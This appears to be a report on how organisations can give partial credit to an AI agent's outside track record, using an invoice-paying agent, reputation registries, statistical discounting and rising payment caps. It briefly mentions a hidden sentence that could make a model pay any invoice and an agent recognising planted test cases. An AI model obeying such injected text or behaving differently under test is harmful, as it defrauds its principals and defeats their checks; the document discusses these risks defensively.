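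The nearest precedent for a fault in a shared model is an outdated signing algorithm, not the failure of one certificate authority. An intruder at DigiNotar could compromise only what DigiNotar signed. But if attackers discover a sentence that makes a popular model pay any invoice containing it, references for every agent on that model become unreliable the same day, however careful the issuers were. Browsers can reject every certificate that uses a broken algorithm because each certificate names its algorithm. ERC-8004's ratings and the passport don't name the model, so B couldn't tell which references to discard.

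### Why bad reports need separate treatment

There is a good case for helping complaints travel further than praise, because B learns more from one bad report than from one good one. If C adds one confirmed failure on a comparable invoice to A's 3,000 clean ones, the estimated failure rate (the mean under a uniform prior) doubles, and it would take another 3,000 clean invoices to bring it back down. Complaints are also less likely to spread on their own, since a vendor will circulate praise without being asked but C gains nothing by warning B.

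A false complaint could spread just as far. Imagine 10,000 agents, of which 100 pay fraudulent suppliers, and half of those attract a complaint. If 2% of the other 9,900 attract a false one, from a rival or a customer who wants a refund, there are 50 true complaints and 198 false ones. If a rule excluded every agent with a complaint, about four in five exclusions would be mistaken. Suppose complainants had to attach evidence, such as a bank record, and this cut the share of the 9,900 with a false complaint to 0.1% without discouraging true complaints. About ten false complaints would remain, and five in six complaints would be true.

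A vendor also needs a way to appeal. Under *ERC-8004*, anyone can attach a public reply to a rating, for example to show that the agent's operator gave a refund. But the reply doesn't change the average, and only C can revoke C's rating, so the vendor has to appeal to its accuser. The permanent record that makes whitewashing harder also keeps a mistaken accusation visible. The passport draft allows a marketplace's staff to demote an agent if they log the decision, but it sets out no appeal procedure. In the linked payment system, every refund counts as a failed session, even if the client was at fault.

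One remedy is to make false ratings expensive. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* suggests that reviewers could put down a deposit that they would lose if someone successfully disputed their rating. This could also discourage honest complaints. If C had to risk $1,000 and thought it had a one-in-five chance of wrongly losing the deposit, warning B would cost it $200 on average.

Somebody would also have to judge the dispute. In an online discussion of *ERC-8004*, a developer describes software that settles disputes over computations and records the result in both the validation and reputation registries. That works when others can repeat the computation, but it would not settle whether C's supplier was fraudulent or whether the agent should have noticed.

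Evidence that would convince B may be confidential. C would have to reveal the supplier, the amount and the check that failed, and admit that it lost money. If B is a competitor, C might prefer to let it hire a bad agent. In university login federations, victims can send details of an incident privately to a member's security contact. A reputation scheme could publish the model version, the permission involved and the kind of failure, and similarly let an investigator see the rest in confidence.

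An agent's status while an accusation is being investigated also matters. *A Trust and Authentication Framework for Cross-Domain Agent-to-Agent Communications* (King, Ramdhany and Liu, 2026) distinguishes suspending an agent's credential during an investigation from revoking it, which is meant to be permanent. Relying parties should be able to see whether a credential is suspended or revoked. An issuer that revokes a credential must record the time and the reason, and one that lifts a suspension must log that too.

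The same distinction could apply to a complaint about conduct. C's report might suspend only the agent's credit for releasing payments, while the agent continued to queue invoices. If the accusation were false, the vendor would then lose some business for a few weeks, but keep its name. However, King and colleagues want an explicit decision before a suspension ends, so it would stay in place if the investigator did nothing. Because a small vendor might not survive that, a suspension based on an unproven complaint should lapse after a fixed time.

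### Who could govern agent registries

Browser makers can expel a certificate authority because almost everyone reaches websites through their software. No one has a similar position for agents. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* counts ERC-8004 registrations on more than 23 blockchains, and no party can remove a dishonest reviewer from all of those chains. Under the Agent Name Service draft, any organisation may run a registration authority, a log or a scoring service. The name service's monitor can publish discrepancies but can't revoke a registration. This separation is sensible because it prevents a faulty monitor from shutting down an honest agent by itself, but it also means someone else has to act on the monitor's findings.

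The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software projects, took on the Agent Name Service on 10 November 2026, with support from eleven organisations. A steering committee now governs the specification and, according to the Agent Name Service website, guides decisions escalated to it. This arrangement is more neutral than control by GoDaddy, but writing a standard is a different job from deciding whether C's complaint is true.

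One part of the draft does resemble a browser's root store. Once there are several registration authorities, an agent's software would download a list of those that comply with the rules. Whoever keeps the list could exclude a careless authority, but presumably only for poor identity checks, since these authorities don't assess agents' conduct.

A central authority for conduct could require incident reports, set common scales, hear appeals and make decisions that apply to everyone. Its mistakes would also affect everyone, and a vendor it wrongly excluded could lose all its customers at once. Andrew Shikiar heads the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that promotes passkeys. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), he argues that no single company should try to underpin trust in agents' transactions. He cites the browser padlock and OAuth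 as open standards that worked at a large scale. They did, but browser makers still had to police the certificate authorities behind the padlock, and the OAuth tokens that intruders stole from Drift worked as designed.

Open registries avoid a single gatekeeper but are vulnerable to fake reviewers. *AgentValve* (2026) also points out that a global score doesn't limit the money at risk, so B could lose any amount if its software paid every agent with a high enough score. The paper describes networks in which creating fake identities can't win more trust from honest members. For example, B might risk up to $5,000 on A's word, and A up to $2,000 on the vendor. Even if the vendor created a thousand fake customers that vouched for one another, B could lose no more than $2,000 through A, provided A trusted none of the fakes. Such a network needs no central judge, but it only caps B's loss and doesn't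 predict how the agent will behave. An honest vendor that nobody knows would also get no work through it.

The most workable arrangement is probably open records with several gatekeepers, each deciding for its own users. Banks, payment networks and large marketplaces are best placed to do this, because an agent can't move much money without them. Mastercard already runs a platform for purchases by agents. A payment network could refuse an agent after repeated fraud, much as a browser refuses a certificate. The company behind a model could also warn all its customers about a flaw their agents share.

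These companies have conflicts of interest, since payment networks earn fees from busy agents and an AI company would be publicizing a fault in its own product. They should publish their reasons and let vendors reply. If one of them excluded an honest vendor, the others could read the evidence and decide differently, and the vendor would still have customers while it appealed.

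## Rules for giving an outside record partial credit

As long as no central authority judges agents' conduct, B has to turn A's record into permissions itself. It can do so in five steps:

1. Confirm that the vendor would supply the version and configuration that earned the record. If the model has changed, past successes count for nothing until somebody tests the new one, but confirmed failures stay.
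2. Sort B's work by task type and by permission, and count only the outside cases that match.
3. Give those cases a weight between 0 and 1. The weight should be lower the more B's setting differs from A's, and the less B trusts A's reporting.
4. Add B's own results at full weight, calculate an upper bound on the failure rate, and compare it with the break-even rate for that work.
5. Grant the permission if the bound is below the break-even rate. Otherwise, keep a person in charge or reduce the amount at risk, and collect local results.

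### How much an outside case counts

Medical statisticians face the third step when they have old trial data from somewhat different patients. One common tool is the *power prior*, which Ibrahim and Chen introduced in 2000. As *The scale transformed power prior for use with historical data* (2021) explains, a weight of 0 discards the old data and a weight of 1 counts old and new cases equally. Starting from a uniform prior, B's estimate is:

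failure rate = (1 + w·f₀ + f) ÷ (2 + w·n₀ + n)

Here n₀ and f₀ are the numbers of cases and failures in A's record, n and f are the same counts at B, and w is the weight given to A's record. The full distribution is Beta(1 + w·f₀ + f, 1 + w·(n₀ − f₀) + n − f).

Suppose A's log has 2,940 clean routine invoices, but the agent fails on 2% of B's. B's estimate would then develop like this:

| B's own invoices | Failures | w = 0 | w = 0.1 | w = 1 |
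|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 0.34% | 0.03% |
| 100 | 2 | 2.9% | 0.76% | 0.10% |
| 300 | 6 | 2.3% | 1.2% | 0.22% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 2.1% | 1.6% | 0.53% |
| 3,000 | 60 | 2.0% | 1.9% | 1.0% |

With a weight of 0.1, A's log counts as 294 invoices, so B's own results soon outweigh it. At full weight, the estimate of B's failure rate would still be half the true rate after B had processed 3,000 invoices.

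Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, derives the weight that gives the best predictions on average. For outcomes that are either success or failure, it is

w = 1 ÷ (1 + 2·n₀·D)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the outcomes at A and B differ. If D is zero, the old cases count in full. Otherwise, the old record can never be worth more than 1/(2D) local cases, however long it is. If the success rate was 30% in one setting and is 50% in the other, that limit is about six.

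Suppose B fears that the agent fails on 0.1% of A's routine invoices and 0.3% of B's. The formula then gives a weight of about 0.16 and a limit of about 550 cases. B might lower the weight to 0.1 because A's clerks could have missed some errors. Reznik checked the formula against exact calculations for rates between 20% and 50%, so it is only a rough guide for failures this rare.

A low weight alone doesn't protect B from an invented log, because a million invented invoices weighted at one tenth still count as 100,000. B should also limit how many cases any one issuer can contribute, for example to 300 after weighting. B can give each issuer its own weight, as some methods in *Posterior Quantification of Borrowing from Multiple Historical Control Data* (2026) do for separate medical studies.

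B might prefer to let the data determine the weight. Shen, Carvalho and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior*, proved that under a popular method for this, with enough data, the weight falls to zero if the old and new data differ at all, but doesn't reach one even when they agree fully. Reznik considers the fall to zero correct, since a tiny share of an enormous record can still amount to a useful number of cases. The failure to reach one is a real loss. B should choose the weight in advance anyway, because a handful of local failures is too little data to estimate it well.

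B should not use the power prior for confirmed failures. The method gives successes and failures the same weight, so C's payment to a fraudulent supplier would count as a tenth of a failure. B receives few reports of such failures, so discounting them would be unwise.

### The invoice agent on day one

Assume that B gets the same version of the agent and that a clerk at B releases every payment. A failure then costs $200, and the break-even rate is 5%. With no failures so far, the upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/(1 + w·n₀ + n)), which gives:

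| Task | Cases at A | Counted at 0.1 | Upper bound on day one | Clean local cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queue routine invoices | 2,940 | 294 | 1.0% | 0 |
| Queue disputed invoices | 60 | 6 | 35% | 52 |
| Queue foreign-currency invoices | 0 | 0 | 95% | 58 |

So B can let the agent queue routine invoices immediately. On disputed ones, the agent can suggest an answer while a clerk works out the right one independently. Since 30% of B's invoices are disputed, B would see 52 disputed ones in the first 170 or so invoices. Only 5% are foreign, so B would need about 1,160 invoices to see 58 foreign ones. It could reach 58 sooner by running the agent on old foreign invoices with known answers. If the agent fails once in a trial, the total needed rises from 58 cases to 92.

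The agent gets no credit for releasing payments, because it never released one at A.

### How the limits rise and fall

B can begin by having the agent record which payments it would release while a clerk makes the actual decisions. Digital NSW's *AI agent usage and deployment guidance* (2025), written for the government of New South Wales, recommends comparing people alone, AI alone and the two together. The comparison could show, for example, that clerks catch fewer errors when they can see the agent's answer.

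A parallel run still shows only how the agent behaves when a clerk makes the final decision. To learn more, B has to let the agent release some real payments on its own. These should be small, go only to approved suppliers, and be easy to recall. B audits each one afterwards, because a payment nobody has checked can't count as clean.

The cap on each payment can rise with the number of clean ones. With a saving of $10 per payment, the rule of three and the break-even rate together allow a possible loss of up to 10n/3 dollars per payment after n clean ones:

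- after 60 clean payments, $200
- after 300, $1,000
- after 3,000, $10,000.

This rule assumes that the agent handles large payments as reliably as small ones, and that nobody is waiting for the cap to rise before stealing. A clerk should therefore approve the first payments in each new range. All copies of the agent should share one daily limit, and the operator's deposit should exceed what the copies could together take before an audit.

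One honest mistake in 300 payments would lower the cap from $1,000 to about $630. A diverted payment, a concealed error or an undisclosed change of model should end the agent's authority to pay.

When the agent's model changes, B should reset its own count as well as A's. Digital NSW advises agencies to monitor changes to models, prompts and other components that may affect an agent's behaviour. B can restore part of the credit by testing the new version on its stored invoices. As long as the agent and the work stay the same, B needn't reduce the weight of A's record each month. Reznik shows that a constant weight is close to the best choice at every stage, because new local cases make the old ones a smaller share of the total.

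### Graduated authority and limits on actions

The rising cap is a version of the graduated authority that Tomašev and colleagues propose. In their scheme, agents with little trust face value caps and mandatory oversight, while those with high reputations work with minimal intervention. Permissions also depend on the task:

- For routine, reversible work, an agent can hold a standing permission, which it might earn through a certificate or a high enough reputation score.
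- For high-stakes work, it gets access only for the duration of the task, and a person may have to approve it first.
- An agent that passes part of a job to another agent can pass on only the permissions which that part requires.
- If its reputation drops suddenly or a monitor notices suspicious behaviour, its access ends at once.

Nobody has tested the whole scheme. An operator may build up a reputation in order to cheat, so B should use local results to decide whether the agent may make payments, and should keep some cap on those payments however good the results are.

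*Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for senior leaders in public services and established businesses, starts from the opposite case, where the organisation receiving a request may know nothing about the agent. An agent working through a customer's own browser can look exactly like the customer. Loosemore recommends checking who sent the request and what that person allowed, where such evidence exists. Before any action that matters, the organisation should also apply its own limits: a spending cap, a fresh confirmation from the person, a receipt and a way to undo the action. These limits work equally well against an honest agent that someone has hijacked.

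Loosemore writes mainly about agents acting for consumers, but B could use the same limits for the invoice agent. The law firm Ashfords lists similar limits in *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?*, including approved payees, a maximum frequency and a reliable way to pause the agent. B's bank or payment software should enforce the limits, since an agent that misreads an invoice may also misread an instruction to stay within them.

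Limits reduce a loss but don't repay it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest a deposit, which the agent's side would put up before starting a task. The client can challenge the result within a fixed period by putting up an equal sum, and a panel settles the dispute if software can't. An error found after that period affects only the agent's reputation, so B would want the period to be long enough to include its year-end audit.

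Insurance could cover part of the remaining risk. The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* lists an American Express launch in April 2026 as the first protection a card scheme has offered for agents' purchases. A policy for supplier payments would be harder to price, because agents that share a model can fail at the same time.

### Surgeons who work at several hospitals

Most people have one employer at a time, which makes it hard to measure how well human performance carries over between workplaces. In *The Effect of Organizational Context on Individual Performance*, Huckman and Pisano (2003) studied more than 38,000 coronary bypass operations by 203 surgeons at 43 hospitals in Pennsylvania in 1994 and 1995. In an average quarter, about 30% of the surgeons operated at more than one hospital. The nurses, anaesthetists and technicians typically worked for only one, so a surgeon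 who switched hospitals also changed teams.

The researchers estimated each patient's chance of dying in hospital, allowing for how ill the patient was. They compared this with how many bypass operations the surgeon had performed in the previous quarter, at the same hospital and elsewhere. A large increase (one standard deviation) in operations at the same hospital went with a death rate 0.34 percentage points lower, when the average predicted rate was 1.8%. A similar increase at other hospitals went with a reduction of 0.01 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Allowing for the past death rates of the surgeon and the hospital hardly changed these results.

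One surgeon, whom the researchers chose as a stark example, lost 0.7% of his patients at his main hospital and 6.8% at another. Even after adjustment for the patients' health, his death rate at the second hospital was five times as high.

A surgeon's past death rate across all hospitals still helped predict how the next patient would do. But that rate included operations at the hospital treating the next patient, so the result doesn't show how well an outside record predicts on its own.

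Huckman and Pisano consider two explanations: surgeons may work better with a team they know, or busy surgeons may be able to demand the hospital's best staff. When they adjusted for each surgeon's share of the hospital's operations, the difference between the effects of the two kinds of experience was no longer statistically significant. The published version, *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance* (2006), offers preliminary evidence for the familiarity explanation.

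Surgeons also improve with practice, whereas a model's weights stay fixed between updates, so the figures don't show how much A's invoices should count at B. The case for a local trial still applies, because the agent would work with different clerks, folders and suppliers at B than it did at A.

Evidence from online work supports matching the task types in an outside record to those in the new deployment. Kokkodis and Ipeirotis (2016), in *Reputation Transferability in Online Labor Markets*, used over a million completed tasks to predict workers' performance. Their predictions were up to 25% more accurate when they accounted for the category of work in which a worker had earned earlier feedback than when they used feedback in simpler ways.

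Clients also seem to discount outside ratings without being told to. In *The duality of reputation portability* (Tran Nhat, Thäter and Teubner, 2024), 239 people chose among four workers, some with ratings from another platform. The number of imported ratings had about 35% of the effect of the number of local ratings. The experiment measured how much clients trusted outside ratings, not how well those ratings predicted later work, so it doesn't support using 0.35 as the weight for A's record.

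### Costs, newcomers and rare disasters

Local trials cost money. In the example, B can use A's log to skip 58 checks on routine invoices and 6 on disputed ones, which saves $640 at $10 each. B still has to pay for the other checks. Testing 58 foreign invoices would cost another $580, which seems reasonable, but auditing 3,000 payments to justify a $10,000 cap could cost up to $30,000. A company that makes few large payments may do better to leave them with a clerk permanently.

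Caps that rise with local results also favour existing vendors, because a newcomer starts at $200 even if its agent is better. Outside credit helps newcomers to B, but mostly those with long records elsewhere. Tran Nhat and colleagues warn that portable ratings could concentrate demand on workers who are already successful. The limit on each issuer's contribution reduces the advantage of a long record. At a weight of 0.1 and a limit of 300, a million clean invoices at A would earn no more credit than 3,000.

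Vendors without a record can lower their price. Cui (2025), in *Bidding for Reputation*, finds that new workers on a large online labour platform bid low at first and raise their bids once they have experience and reviews. A free first month at B would serve the same purpose.

The weight is partly a guess, but the decision often doesn't depend on it. If B halved the weight to 0.05 or doubled it to 0.2, the bound for routine invoices would be 2.0% or 0.5%, both well below 5%. Reznik finds that doubling the best weight reduces predictive accuracy only slightly, and that a rough estimate of the difference between settings is enough. But if the break-even rate were 1%, the agent would pass at 0.2 and fail at 0.05. B should then collect more local cases instead of arguing about the weight.

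No affordable trial can rule out a disaster that happens once in 100,000 payments. B can plant some dangerous cases in the trial, such as an invoice with altered bank details, but only those it thinks of, and the agent may recognise them as tests. For the dangers it misses, B has to rely on caps, delays, deposits and insurance, which limit the damage even if nobody foresaw the cause.

### What a transferable record should contain

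The procedure works only if A's record includes the facts that each step needs. For the invoice agent, the minimum would be:

| Field | What A should enter |
|---|---|
| Issuer and operator | A's signature, and the name of the company that ran the agent |
| Configuration | Model version, instructions, tools, memory and permissions, with the date of each change |
| Period and coverage | Start and end dates, and whether the log includes every invoice the agent received |
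| Tasks | Number of each type, including those the agent refused or passed to a clerk |
| Outcomes | Failures of each type, blocked attempts, and A's definition of a serious error |
| Stakes | Typical and largest amounts, and what the agent could do without approval |
| Supervision | Who checked the work, how often, and how A looked for late errors |
| Status | Expiry date, open complaints, and where to check for withdrawal |

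A could replace the instructions with a fingerprint and give amounts in ranges, to avoid revealing its suppliers or prices.

The receipts that Tomašev and colleagues propose cover less. Each certifies that an agent completed a particular task on a particular date to a given specification. Clients issue them only for successful work, so B couldn't work out how often the agent failed even from a thousand receipts.

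If A leaves a field blank, B should assume the least favourable plausible answer. A log without a model version gets a weight of zero, and a log that doesn't separate disputed invoices from routine ones gets no credit for disputed ones. This rule gives vendors a reason to ask their customers for complete records.
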